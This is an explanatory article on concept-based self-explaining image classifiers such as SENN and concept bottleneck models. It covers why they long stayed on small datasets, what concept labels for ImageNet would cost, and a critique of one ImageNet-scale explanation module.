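# Concept-based self-explaining image classifiers at ImageNet scale

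## What concept-based self-explaining models are, and where they have been tested

A concept-based self-explaining image classifier is a neural network that assigns a picture a class, such as "goldfinch" or "fire engine", and also outputs the properties of the picture that led to that class. Researchers call these properties concepts. Some concepts have names, such as "striped" or "has wings", while people have to identify the others from the pictures that score highest on them. The aim is to let people check the reasons for a prediction as well as the prediction.

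Concept-based self-explaining models in their present form date from about 2018, and most work on them used small datasets. For years they could not handle ImageNet, the standard large test of image classification, which has 1,000 classes, about 1.28 million training images and no concept labels.

### From a picture to a class by way of concepts

Take a photograph of a small bird. A large network, the backbone, turns the pixels into a vector of features: hundreds or thousands of numbers, few of which mean anything to a person. A much smaller concept layer turns that vector into concept scores, one number for each concept. The final layer then multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the products, once for every class. With three concepts, two classes and invented numbers, the sum looks like this:

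| Concept | Score | Weight for American goldfinch | Contribution | Weight for yellow warbler | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yellow belly | 0.9 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| black crown | 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.2 | −1.0 | −0.8 |
| webbed feet | 0.1 | −3.0 | −0.3 | −2.0 | −0.2 |
| **Class score** | | | **2.7** | | **0.8** |

The model predicts goldfinch, and the contributions are the explanation. The yellow belly adds equally to both birds' scores, so the black crown makes the difference. A user who thinks the dark patch is only a shadow can set the black crown's score to 0 by hand, which is called an intervention. The goldfinch's score then drops to 1.5, the warbler's rises to 1.6, and the prediction changes to warbler.

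*On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) writes the whole chain as h ∘ π ∘ f, where f is the backbone, π is the concept projection and h is the classifier. A model that predicts the class from the concept scores alone is a concept bottleneck model (CBM), a term from *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh and colleagues, 2020). Real CBMs can have several hundred concepts, too many for a person to read through each one's contribution, so designers often make the final layer sparse, which means that most of its weights are zero. An older design, the self-explaining neural network (SENN) from *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2018), learns its concepts without labels and computes new weights for every image.

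The table fully explains the last step, but it doesn't show how the backbone and the concept layer arrived at 0.9 for "yellow belly", or whether that number corresponds to yellow bellies at all.

### Why build the explanation in

The usual alternative is to train an ordinary classifier for accuracy and analyse it afterwards with a separate tool, which gives a post-hoc explanation. A saliency map, for instance, colours each pixel by how strongly it affected the class score. An ante-hoc explanation comes from a part of the model that its designers built to provide one, like the weighted sum above.

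The main argument for building the explanation into the classifier is that there is then no separate explanation tool to suspect when an explanation looks wrong. Suppose a saliency map for the goldfinch highlights the branch instead of the bird. The classifier may rely on branches, which is a fault worth fixing, or it may be sound and the map misleading. Sarkar, Vijaykeerthy and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Framework for Learning Ante-hoc Explainable Models via Concepts* that it is not easy to find out which. In a CBM, a large contribution from "branch" is a term in the sum that produced the prediction.

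Other arguments concern how post-hoc methods work. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola object that these methods explain each input separately, so two nearly identical pictures can receive contradictory explanations. Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020), in *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*, criticize tools that look for a concept as a direction in the feature space of a trained network. Such tools rely on the network keeping different concepts apart, which nothing in ordinary training makes it do. In a standard ResNet18, a fairly small backbone, images of two different concepts had features almost as similar as images of the same concept. The ratio of the two similarities averaged 0.94, where 1 would mean no separation, and it fell to 0.35 with their own module in the network. Koh and colleagues add that post-hoc analysis does not permit interventions. Even if someone finds a combination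 of neurons that predicts "black crown" well, it remains unclear how to change the activations so that only this concept changes.

The case against self-explaining models is mostly about accuracy. *A Framework to Learn with Interpretation* (Parekh, Mozharovskyi and d'Alché-Buc, 2021) notes that a post-hoc method cannot harm the classifier it explains, whereas a model that has to be interpretable may classify worse. The argument from ambiguity is also weaker than it first appears, because some of the doubt moves from the explanation tool to the concept scores. If a CBM gives a high score for "webbed feet" on a goldfinch, the bottleneck guarantees that the score entered the sum, but the concept layer may have learned to respond to water in the background.

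### The dispute over the word "ante-hoc"

Most concept-based models at ImageNet scale start from a backbone trained by someone else. Their designers freeze the backbone's weights and train only the concept layer and the final layer. Only the part after the backbone is therefore interpretable by design, and researchers disagree about what to call such models.

Classifying concept-based models as ante-hoc or post-hoc used to be simpler. *Concept Bottleneck Model with Additional Unsupervised Concepts* (Sawada and Nakamura, 2022) grouped SENN, the original CBM and concept whitening as "ante-hoc". In the same year, *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou, 2022) showed how to turn an already trained network into a CBM, and called the result a "post-hoc" CBM. *Dividing and Conquering a BlackBox to a Mixture of Interpretable Models* (Ghosh and colleagues, 2023) accordingly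 lists that method among post-hoc explanations, and lists the original CBM and Sarkar and colleagues' model as interpretable by design. Schmalwasser and colleagues use "post-hoc CBM" for all frozen-backbone models, including the widely used Label-free CBM from *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023).

*Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026) also freezes the backbone, and describes CBMs as "ante-hoc" and its own as "interpretable-by-design". Papers from 2026 therefore give the same architecture opposite labels.

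Part of the disagreement is about what makes a model post-hoc. If the criterion is when the features were learned, a model with a frozen backbone is post-hoc. If the criterion is what produces the prediction, the concept layer and the final layer are as much a built-in part of the model as in any other CBM. The second criterion seems more useful because it separates models that predict through their explanations from tools that explain a prediction made elsewhere. Models that meet it are still partly opaque, since the route from pixels to concept scores is hard to interpret even in the original CBM. Freezing the backbone differs only in that its features were not trained to represent the concepts.

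In *Post-hoc Self-Explanation of CNNs*, Boubekki and Clemmensen (2026) prove that an ordinary convolutional network, the standard type of image classifier for most of the 2010s, already fits a common definition of a self-explainable model. Its class weights serve as prototypes, or typical examples to which the network compares the picture. Meeting this definition does not guarantee good prototypes. The average cosine similarity between the class weights and the features of their own class was only about 0.5, where 1 would be a perfect match, while cluster centres computed from the data reached 0.79 to 0.93.

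### Three tools that recur

A vision-language model scores how well a text fits an image. The best-known one, CLIP, has an image encoder and a text encoder that produce vectors of the same length, and its score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) obtains concept scores by comparing each image with the text of each concept in this way, then subtracting the mean over the training data and dividing by the standard deviation. Nobody has to label the images, but the scores are only as good as the vision-language model's ability to match images with phrases like "black crown".

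A sparse autoencoder rewrites the backbone's feature vector as a longer list of units, only a few of which are active for any one image. In the version that De Santis and colleagues use, an encoder computes the units h from the features a, and a decoder reconstructs the features approximately as â. Training minimises ‖a − â‖² + λ‖h‖₁, where the first term penalises reconstruction error, the second penalises activity, and λ sets the balance between them. Ideally, each unit responds to one recognisable thing, such as feathers or wheels, but the formula doesn't ensure this. The units also have to be named after training.

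A linear probe, the unexplained model used for comparison, is a single linear layer trained directly on the backbone's features to predict the classes, with no concepts in between. If a probe classifies 80% of test images correctly and a CBM on the same backbone classifies 75%, using concepts has lowered accuracy by five percentage points. The CBMs of the early 2020s usually did worse than unexplained models. Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Explain via Any Concept*, remark that all the earlier models they reviewed fell short of their black-box counterparts.

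### The datasets

Five datasets account for much of the record. The sizes of CIFAR-10, AwA2 and CUB-200 below follow Sarkar and colleagues.

| Dataset | Pictures | Classes | Images | Concept labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | photographs of 32 × 32 pixels | 10 | 60,000 | none |
| AwA2 | animals | 50 | 37,322 | 85 attributes |
| CUB-200 | birds | 200 | 6,033 in the 2010 edition; more in that of 2011 | 312 attributes |
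| Places365 | scenes, such as bedrooms and airfields | 365 | about 1.8 million for training | none |
| ImageNet | objects and animals | 1,000 | about 1.28 million for training | none |

Only small datasets have concept labels. Labelling every ImageNet training image for as many attributes as CUB-200 has would take about 400 million yes-or-no judgements.

The number of classes matters separately from the number of images, because a short list of coarse concepts can do well on ten classes and fail on a thousand. In CIFAR-10, "has a beak" nearly identifies the class, since only one of the ten is a bird. ImageNet has dozens of bird classes, and the same concept does little to distinguish them.

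### Who tested on what

| Method | Tested on |
|---|---|
| SENN (Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2018) | MNIST (handwritten digits), tabular data; CIFAR-10 for illustration only |
| Original CBM (Koh and colleagues, 2020) | CUB-200, knee X-rays |
| Concept whitening (Chen and colleagues, 2020) | Places365, skin lesions |
| FLINT (Parekh and colleagues, 2021) | MNIST, FashionMNIST (clothing), CIFAR-10, QuickDraw (sketches) |
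| Sarkar and colleagues (2021) | CIFAR-10, AwA2, CUB-200, ImageNet |

Sarkar and colleagues state that, to their knowledge, theirs was the first ante-hoc method with results on a dataset as large as ImageNet. They also ran SENN on ImageNet as a baseline, which SENN's inventors had not done.

Concept whitening was tested on Places365, which has more training images than ImageNet, so it appears to be a counterexample. Chen and colleagues took pretrained networks, replaced one normalisation layer with a module that aligns chosen axes of the feature space with chosen concepts, and trained for one more pass over the data. Accuracy barely changed, going from 54.7% to 54.9% for a ResNet50 and from 53.6% to 53.3% for a VGG16.

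Concept whitening was tested with very few concepts, however. Places365 has no concept labels, so the examples came from MS COCO, a separate dataset of labelled everyday objects. The accuracy test used three concepts at a time, and other experiments used up to nine. The remaining axes had no assigned concepts, but the classifier still used them. In the skin-lesion study, two of the layer's 512 axes stood for concepts (the patient's age and the lesion's size), but the axis that mattered most for the diagnosis had no assigned concept. From the images that activated it most, the researchers guessed that it had to do with the lesion's border. They acknowledge that the method "only enlightens what the network is doing". Concept whitening did work at large scale, but it labelled a few directions inside a classifier and did not explain 365 classes by concepts, so it is at most a partial exception.

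Small tests are still common in 2026, even though backbones are now much stronger. *ANYBOTTLE* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) builds compact CBMs from sparse autoencoder units. Four of its six image datasets are subsets of ImageNet with 10 to 20 classes, and the other two cover 102 kinds of flower and seven kinds of skin lesion. Tapli and colleagues ran the diagnostic experiments for their CBM-Suite framework on ImageNet100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Boubekki and Clemmensen used MNIST, CUB-200 and the ten-class STL10, and say their main limitation is that their clustering step is hard to scale to large datasets.

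Some of these choices have good reasons. Besides the standard benchmarks CUB-200, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, Schmalwasser and colleagues used Elements, a synthetic dataset whose true concepts are known, so that they could compare concept scores with the truth. The choice of data matters more for AnyBottle, because its central claim is that a small vocabulary suffices. Twenty classes are a mild test of that claim, and the result gives little indication of how many concepts a thousand classes would need.

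## What kept earlier methods on small datasets

The two founding designs, SENN and the original CBM, stayed on small datasets for different reasons. SENN needs more computation as the number of classes grows. It could still have been trained on ImageNet with enough computing power, but the SENN paper left larger image datasets to future work. The original CBM takes little more computation to train than an ordinary classifier, but it needs concept labels, which ImageNet lacks. The missing labels were the only strict barrier, and people could have supplied them far more cheaply than the usual estimate suggests. Deciding which concepts a thousand classes need was the problem that more money or computing power would not have solved.

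### How SENN works

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola start from linear regression, f(x) = θ₁x₁ + … + θₙxₙ, which people can read because each weight θᵢ gives the effect of one input. They then make two changes. A neural network computes the weights afresh for every image, and concept scores take the place of pixels, which mean little one by one. The prediction becomes

f(x) = θ(x)ᵀh(x) = θ₁(x)h₁(x) + … + θₖ(x)hₖ(x)

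where h is the concept encoder, θ is the relevance network and k is the number of concepts. With several classes, θ supplies a weight for every concept and every class, and the formula gives one score per class. The explanation is the list of pairs hᵢ(x) and θᵢ(x) for the predicted class: how strongly each concept is present, and how much it counts. In a CBM, "black crown" has the same weight for goldfinch in every picture. In SENN the weight could be 1.5 for one photograph and −4 for the next.

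That freedom is a problem. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola admit that, without further constraints, the model would be no more interpretable than any other deep network. The concept encoder could output the number 1 for everything while the relevance network did all the classifying. Their training loss therefore has three terms:

L_y(f(x), y) + λ L_θ(f) + ξ L_h(x, x̂)

L_y penalises wrong class predictions. A decoder reconstructs the image from the concept scores alone, and the reconstruction loss L_h measures how far the result x̂ is from the original x, so the scores have to retain information about the image. The concept encoder also has to keep most scores near zero, so that each image uses few concepts.

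L_θ is the stability penalty, which stops the weights from changing much between similar images:

L_θ = ‖∇ₓf(x) − θ(x)ᵀJₕ(x)‖

Here ∇ₓf(x) gives the change in the class score for a small change in each pixel, and Jₕ(x), the Jacobian of h, gives the same for each concept score. If the weights were constant, the chain rule would make the two terms equal and the penalty zero. Since the weights vary, the product rule gives ∇ₓf = θᵀJₕ + hᵀJ_θ, so the norm contains only hᵀJ_θ, the part of the change in the class score that comes from changes in the weights. When the penalty is small, the model behaves near each image like the weighted sum in its explanation. Dropping the penalty would avoid most of the computation described below but remove the main reason to believe the weights.

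### What SENN costs at a thousand classes

For every image, SENN computes one relevance value for each pair of concept and class. Ten concepts and ten classes make 100 values, and 100 concepts and 1,000 classes make 100,000. In the CIFAR-10 version of SENN, a layer of 128 units feeds these outputs, so the last step alone would grow from 12,800 weights to 12.8 million, more than the roughly 11.7 million in an entire ResNet18. A CBM with 100 concepts and 1,000 classes also has 100,000 weights in its final layer, but it uses the same weights for every image.

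This makes the network heavy but not impossible, since 100,000 numbers take up only 0.4 megabytes. The memory needed for the stability penalty grows much faster. With several classes, ∇ₓf is a table with one row per class and one column per pixel value. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values (32 × 32 pixels in three colours), so with 10 classes its table has 30,720 entries. An ImageNet image at the usual 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 pixel values, so with 1,000 classes its table has about 150 million entries and takes up about 600 megabytes.

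Computing time grows too. Backpropagation, the standard way to compute gradients, produces one row of such a table per backward pass through the network. The exact penalty takes one pass per class and one per concept, which means 20 passes for ten classes and ten concepts, and 1,100 for 1,000 classes and 100 concepts. Training also requires differentiating the penalty through all of those passes.

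*Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Discriminative Models* (2017), which came out half a year before SENN, had already described a shortcut for a simpler penalty on the size of ∇ₓf. Its method multiplies the table of derivatives by a random vector v with one entry per class and penalises the single row that results. This divides the work by the number of classes, and it did not reduce accuracy. *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization* (2019) likewise reports a negligible difference between the exact penalty and a single random projection. Both comparisons used MNIST, so they are weak evidence about ImageNet.

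In principle, the trick carries over to SENN's formula. The product vᵀ∇ₓf is the gradient of one number, v·f(x), and vᵀθᵀJₕ is the gradient of another, provided that θ stays fixed during that pass. A squared version of SENN's penalty would then need two passes for any number of classes. Penalising only the predicted class, whose explanation people want to read, would also take two.

Koh and colleagues could not run SENN on CUB-200 because the default implementation needed too much memory. They attribute this to the number of classes (200) and concepts (112), which required 22,400 relevance values per image. Their x-ray experiment suggests that this was only part of the problem. With four grades of arthritis and ten concepts, SENN needed just 40 relevance values per image, but memory still limited them to batches of four. The x-rays were large, at 512 × 512 pixels, and Koh and colleagues had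 replaced SENN's small networks with two ResNet18s and a bigger decoder. Their own bottleneck models trained on the same data in batches of eight.

*Concept Bottleneck Model with Additional Unsupervised Concepts* adds two techniques that let SENN handle large images. Sarkar and colleagues ran a SENN baseline on ImageNet with a ResNet18 and reached 58.55%. Their own model needs about 60% of SENN's space and training time and about 1.5 times a CBM's, so SENN needs roughly 2.5 times as much as a CBM. That overhead is real, but it does not support their claim that SENN's extra parameters rule out the deeper backbones people use in practice, since research groups routinely accept larger overheads for other reasons.

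### How the original CBM works

Koh and colleagues' recipe is simple. Take an ordinary network, resize one layer so that it has one unit per concept, and add a loss that pushes each unit towards the label of its concept. If g is the stage that computes the concept scores, f the stage that predicts the class from them, c the vector of true concept labels and y the true class, the joint version minimises

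L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ Σⱼ L_C(gⱼ(x), cⱼ)

where λ sets how much the concepts matter relative to the class. As λ approaches 0, the model becomes an ordinary classifier. Koh and colleagues also tried training the stages separately, with f learning either from the true labels or from the scores that g predicts.

| Training scheme | How the second stage learns | Error on CUB-200 | Error on knee x-rays |
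|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | from true concept labels | 24.0% | 0.435 |
| Sequential | from predicted concept scores | 24.3% | 0.418 |
| Joint | together with the first stage | 19.9% | 0.418 |
| Standard network | without concepts | 17.5% | 0.441 |

The x-ray column gives the root mean square error on a scale of grades from 0 to 3.

The three schemes for training the original concept bottleneck model (CBM) don't get much harder with 1,000 classes. The final layer grows, as in any classifier, and there is no gradient penalty. But all three schemes need concept labels c for the training images, which ImageNet does not provide, so the original CBM could not run on ImageNet without added labels. Sarkar and colleagues therefore marked its ImageNet result as not available.

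Concept labels can partly make up for a shortage of images. On the x-rays, a sequential CBM trained on about a quarter of the data performed about as well as the standard network trained on all of it. CUB-200 showed no such gain. ImageNet has plenty of images but no concept labels, so adding labels to reduce the number of images needed would not have been worth the effort.

### How many labels ImageNet would need

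Kazhdan, Dimanov and colleagues (2020) complain in *Now You See Me (CME)* that CBMs need concept labels for all of the training data, and that these are "often expensive to produce". The 2011 edition of CUB-200 has 11,788 photographs with 312 yes-or-no attributes each, which makes about 3.7 million labels. Labelling ImageNet in the same way would take 400 million judgements. At an optimistic two seconds each, that is some 222,000 hours, or more than a century of full-time work for one person.

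Koh and colleagues processed the 3.7 million labels before training on them. Each label came from a single crowdworker who was not a bird expert, and some workers called a belly red where others chose "rufous", a reddish brown. The researchers therefore took a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crows in the data had black wings, they labelled every crow as having black wings. They also dropped every attribute present in fewer than ten species, which left 112. The model's concept labels then came from a table of 22,400 entries (200 species by 112 attributes), and every photograph of a species received the same labels. Later work, including *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024), has kept this version of the data.

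AwA2, the animal dataset, takes the cheap route from the start. Its attributes apply to whole species, so 4,250 entries cover every picture. The sums for ImageNet look very different when the labels apply to classes:

| Labelling scheme | Sum | Judgements |
|---|---|---|
| AwA2, one label per class and attribute | 50 × 85 | 4,250 |
| CUB-200, every image | 11,788 × 312 | 3.7 million |
| ImageNet, every training image | 1.28 million × 312 | 400 million |
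| ImageNet, one label per class and attribute | 1,000 × 312 | 312,000 |
| ImageNet, 15 images per class | 15,000 × 312 | 4.7 million |

A class-level concept table for ImageNet would have taken less than a tenth of the judgements that CUB-200 required, and even a much longer list of concepts would have been feasible. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) applies the CUB-200 procedure to machine-generated ImageNet labels, with a majority vote for each class, and keeps 3,545 of 5,305 concepts. Its table has about 3.5 million entries, close to the number of labels crowdworkers produced by hand for CUB-200.

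Labelling concepts by class saves work but makes some labels wrong for individual images. Koh and colleagues acknowledge that some birds in a photograph have hidden parts, and that males, females and young of a species can differ. The approximation is tolerable for birds but much worse for many ImageNet classes. Teapots come in many colours and several materials, so a class-level entry for "is blue" is wrong for some teapots whichever way the vote goes. Labels that never vary within a class also let the concept layer predict "webbed feet" correctly by identifying the species, even when the feet are under water. This is one way leakage can arise.

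Labelling only a sample of the images would be a compromise. Kazhdan and colleagues' tool, CME, extracts concepts from an already trained network, and it worked well on CUB-200 with 15 labelled images per species. The last line of the table applies that figure to ImageNet. This is probably too optimistic, because Kazhdan and colleagues used the majority-vote labels. Every picture of a species had the same 112 labels, so 15 pictures already contained all the label information for that species. Labels that differ from picture to picture would probably require a larger sample.

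### Nobody has a list of concepts for a thousand classes

Someone has to choose the concepts before anyone can label images with them. For the datasets in the original CBM experiments, specialists had already chosen them. Birders describe birds by wing colour and beak shape, and radiologists grade arthritis by bone spurs and the narrowing of the joint. No profession sorts pictures into ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so ImageNet has no established set of concepts to use.

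Concepts for ImageNet must be recognisable to people and also distinguish every class from every other. Ten yes-or-no concepts have 1,024 combinations, in principle enough to give each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes its own, but they would have to be as arbitrary as the digits of a serial number, and people could not recognise them in a picture. Recognisable concepts divide the classes unevenly, and the coarse ones are little use within a group of similar classes, such as ImageNet's more than a hundred breeds of dog. If two classes have identical rows in the concept table, even a model that has learned the table perfectly cannot tell them apart. CUB-200 has 19,900 pairs of classes to distinguish, and ImageNet has 499,500.

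Koh and colleagues suggest asking people to name the concepts. In earlier work that they cite, crowdworkers named what distinguished selected pairs of examples, and the resulting concepts were used to recognise painters and deceptive reviews. The approach seems workable for ImageNet, but every revision of the concept list requires new labelling. Adding one concept requires 1,000 judgements if each class is labelled, or 1.28 million if each image is.

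The concepts that separate similar classes also tend to be rare, and CBMs can struggle with rare concepts. For the x-rays, Koh and colleagues discarded eight of the 18 clinical concepts because each was absent from at least 95% of the images. These concepts had too few positive examples to learn from, and keeping them made the grading less accurate. The same rule on ImageNet would discard any concept that applies to fewer than about 50 classes, including most of those that distinguish one spaniel breed from another. But ImageNet is so large that a concept true of only three classes still has nearly 4,000 positive examples, so the 95% rule may be stricter than necessary.

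SENN avoids writing a list, but its designer still has to choose how many concepts it learns. Sarkar and colleagues varied this number in their own model, which also learns concepts without labels, on the ten classes of CIFAR-10:

| Number of concepts | Accuracy | What the concepts covered |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 91.51% | missed important content |
| 10 | 91.68% | no concept for deer |
| 15 | 91.58% | included deer, but had two concepts each for horses, trucks and cars |

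Accuracy isn't a useful guide to how many concepts to use, partly because the class prediction in Sarkar and colleagues' model doesn't pass through the concepts. Ten concepts were too few to cover deer, and increasing the number to 15 added the missing concept but also produced duplicates. Sarkar and colleagues leave choosing the number adaptively and preventing overlap to future work. The SENN they trained on ImageNet also had overlapping concepts. Four responded to round objects or objects with round heads, and another responded to pictures with no obvious visual similarity.

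More concepts also make explanations longer. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's definition of a self-explaining model requires the number of concepts, k, to be small so that people can understand the explanation. In Parekh and colleagues' tests on four small datasets, most of SENN's concepts counted as relevant to a prediction when the threshold was low. If that held for 100 concepts on ImageNet, explaining one image could take more than 50 terms.

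Written concept lists also contain duplicates. *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) ranks a list of more than 300 concepts by relevance and redundancy, and the list includes "color: is green" and "color: is red" twice each. It also includes "price: is cheap", which is hard to judge from a photograph. The method ranks these entries near the bottom, so a designer could cut them, but cutting poor concepts doesn't add the ones that are missing.

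### What the bottleneck costs in accuracy

Concept-based classifiers existed before deep learning became dominant, but ordinary networks soon overtook them in accuracy. The 2018 and 2020 designs narrowed the gap but didn't close it on every dataset. On CUB-200, the original CBM's error rate was 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points higher than the standard network's, depending on the training scheme. On the x-rays, the CBM did slightly better.

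SENN's accuracy loss also varies by dataset. Parekh and colleagues found that SENN was less accurate than an unconstrained network on FashionMNIST (84.2% versus 90.4%) and CIFAR-10 (77.8% versus 84.7%), but not on QuickDraw. The stability penalty doesn't seem to be the main cause, at least on easy data, since accuracy in Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's own MNIST tests was 99.1% without the penalty and 98.7% at its strongest setting.

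Koh and colleagues offer a partial theory of when a bottleneck should help. They analyse linear regression with d inputs and k concepts, where the concept labels have noise of variance σ_C² and the target has noise of variance σ_Y². As the training data grow without limit, the excess error of an independently trained bottleneck, divided by that of a standard model, is at most

(k/d · σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²)

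If there are a tenth as many concepts as inputs, and the concept noise is a tenth of the target noise, the bound is about 0.18, so the bottleneck has less than a fifth of the standard model's excess error. Even if the concepts are as noisy as the target, the bound is 0.55. In this analysis, the bottleneck always does at least as well as the standard model when k is no larger than d.

The formula assumes that the target depends on the input only through the concepts. This is roughly true of arthritis grades, which radiologists assign by looking for bone spurs and narrowed joints. It is doubtful for bird species once the list of concepts is reduced to 112 attributes, and nobody had a list that would make it true for ImageNet. The formula therefore doesn't predict how much accuracy a CBM would lose on ImageNet, and results on the small datasets couldn't show this either.

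Designers can recover some of the lost accuracy by letting training adjust the concept scores to suit the classification task, which is why the joint CBM did best on CUB-200. On the x-rays, Koh and colleagues found that this adjustment can go too far. With λ at 0.01, replacing the predicted concept scores with the true ones made the grades slightly less accurate.

They also consider adding a direct path from the image to the class to make up for missing concepts. Accuracy could then approach that of an ordinary network even with a poor list of concepts. But a user who sets "black crown" to 0 would no longer know what the new prediction means, because the direct path may still carry information about the crown.

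## First approach: train a small explanation module together with the classifier

SENN needs a second network to compute its weights and a gradient penalty to keep those weights stable. Sarkar and colleagues argue that this overhead has kept self-explaining models from being used with the deep backbones common in practice. They replace both components with a few small layers trained together with an ordinary classifier.

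The explanation module needs neither concept labels nor a written list of concepts, so it can be trained on ImageNet, which has neither. It fits onto almost any backbone and adds very little computation after training. Because the module and backbone train together, the backbone's features can adapt to the concepts, whereas a tool applied to a finished network has to use the existing features. SENN's size was a drawback but didn't rule it out, though a method that did the same job with 60% of the resources would still be worth having.

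### How the module works

The backbone in the main experiments is a ResNet18, which turns each picture into 512 features. An ordinary classifier reads these features and predicts the class. The explanation module sits beside that classifier and reads the same features. It has three parts:

- The concept encoder is a single layer that turns the 512 features into concept scores, 100 of them for ImageNet and 10 for CIFAR-10.
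- The concept classifier is another single layer, which predicts the class from the concept scores alone.
- The decoder is a stack of layers that reconstructs the picture from the concept scores.

For ImageNet, the concept encoder has about 51,000 weights (512 × 100) and the concept classifier has 100,000 (100 × 1,000). Together they add 1.3% to the 11.7 million weights of a ResNet18. The decoder is much larger, but Sarkar and colleagues use it only to shape the concepts during training and then discard it.

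All the parts train together on one loss:

L_C + αL_R + βL_F

L_C is the usual penalty for wrong predictions by the ordinary classifier. L_R is a reconstruction loss like SENN's. L_F, the fidelity loss, penalises disagreement between the ordinary classifier and the concept classifier. Sarkar and colleagues set α to 0.0001 and β to 0.1 on every dataset. These values don't show which term matters more, because the three losses are on different scales.

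On ImageNet, the decoder has to produce 150,528 pixel values from 100 numbers, so it can't reconstruct much beyond rough colours and layout. On CIFAR-10 it still seemed to help. Without it, the model classified slightly better, but the images that scored highest on each concept no longer had anything obvious in common.

An optional fourth part rotates each picture by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees during training, and a small extra classifier predicts the angle from the concept scores. This is meant to make the concepts reflect the structure of the picture better. The task is an odd fit for concepts such as "striped" or "yellow", which should score the same whichever way up the picture is. On datasets with attribute labels, such as AwA2 and CUB-200, a further loss term can instead pull each concept score towards its label.

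### The ImageNet results

| Measure on ImageNet, with a ResNet18 | SENN | Sarkar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 58.55% | 65.09% |
| Concept-only accuracy | 58.55% | 59.73% |
| Agreement between the two classifiers | does not apply | 90.22% |
| Accuracy after deleting the strong concepts | 43.91% | 34.52% |
| Training time and memory, relative to SENN | 100% | about 60% |

The 60% matches the timings on CIFAR-10, where one pass over the training data took 11.3 seconds for SENN, 6.9 seconds for the new model and 4.2 seconds for a CBM.

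The pictures that scored highest on the ImageNet concepts are fairly coherent. One concept responded to tigers, cheetahs and several kinds of cat, and another to wolves and dogs. Some sharing between classes is unavoidable with 100 concepts for 1,000 classes. On CIFAR-10, with ten concepts for ten classes, each concept mostly responded to a single class, so an explanation built from these concepts just repeats the prediction.

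Sarkar and colleagues report two values for the concept-only accuracy of what should be the same model. The table that compares models on this measure and the supplement both give 59.73%, but the table that tests the effect of rotation prediction gives 58.73%. The one-point discrepancy matters because the effects are small. The lead over SENN is 1.18 points with the first value and 0.18 with the second. Rotation prediction brought concept-only accuracy to 60.28%, a gain of 0.55 points over the first value or 1.55 over the second. On the other three datasets it gained less than half a point, which makes the 0.55-point gain easier to believe.

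### The prediction bypasses the concepts

The model's 65.09% accuracy comes from the ordinary classifier, which does not use the concept scores. Sarkar and colleagues say they deliberately separated prediction from explanation so that adding explanations would reduce accuracy only slightly. But this means the headline comparison with SENN is between an ordinary classifier and a self-explaining one, and the ordinary one is 6.5 points more accurate. The like-for-like comparison is between the concept-only accuracies, which differ by about a point at most.

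Because the two classifiers are separate, a weighted sum of concept scores exactly explains the concept classifier's output, but it is a guess about how the ordinary classifier made the model's prediction. The two classifiers disagree on 9.78% of the test pictures, and for those pictures the concepts support a class that the model didn't predict. Given the two accuracies and the rate of agreement, the ordinary classifier must have been right and the concept classifier wrong on between 5.4% and 7.6% of all test pictures.

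Agreement on the other 90% is encouraging, but it's weak evidence that the concepts explain the ordinary classifier's predictions. Both classifiers use the same 512 features, and the fidelity loss trains them to give the same answers, so they could agree while relying on different parts of those features. If a user sets the concept for cat-like faces to 0, the concept classifier may change its answer, but the ordinary classifier won't, because it doesn't use the concept score.

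This brings back the ambiguity for which Sarkar and colleagues criticize post-hoc tools. In their model, a strange explanation may come from a fault in the backbone, which both classifiers share, or from one in the concept encoder, which has no effect on the prediction. The module is ante-hoc in that its designers built it into the model and trained it with the rest, but its relation to the prediction is closer to that of a post-hoc tool.

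An easy fix is to discard the ordinary classifier after training and use the concept classifier to make the predictions. The model would then be a genuine bottleneck with 100 unlabelled concepts, the same weights for every picture and an accuracy of about 59%. Based on the tables, it would match SENN on ImageNet with 60% of the training compute.

The classifier is also less accurate than a plain ResNet50, even though it bypasses the concepts, supposedly to protect its accuracy. Sarkar and colleagues tried larger and more modern backbones on ImageNet, but accuracy barely changed: 65.55% with a ResNet34, 66.12% with a ResNet50, 65.91% with a DenseNet-121 and 66.58% with an EfficientNet-B0. Norrenbrock, Rudolph and Rosenhahn (2023) report in *Q-SENN* that a plain ResNet50 reaches 76.1%, about ten points higher.

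The module may cause the shortfall, because the fidelity loss adjusts the ordinary classifier as well as the module and can limit the classifier towards what 100 concepts can express. A weaker training recipe could also be the cause. Training the same backbones with α and β at zero would separate the two explanations, but the published tables include no such run.

### What the deletion test measures

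Sarkar and colleagues also tested whether the concepts matter by deleting them. They scaled the concept scores to between 0 and 1, set every score above a threshold to 0, and predicted the class from the remaining scores. On ImageNet, their model's accuracy fell 25 points, from 59.73% to 34.52%, while SENN's fell 15 points, from 58.55% to 43.91%. Sarkar and colleagues count the larger loss as better because it suggests that the deleted concepts were essential.

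The test has the same limitation as the explanation because its predictions come from the concept classifier. That classifier is a single layer whose only inputs are concept scores, so removing the largest scores is bound to lower its accuracy, whether or not the concepts mean anything to a person. The ordinary classifier's accuracy would have stayed at 65.09% throughout the test.

The comparison with SENN is also uneven. SENN computes its weights from the image, so deleting concept scores leaves those weights intact, and they can still carry information about the class. That alone could explain why SENN lost less. The number of deleted concepts matters too, because a model with more scores above the threshold loses more of its input.

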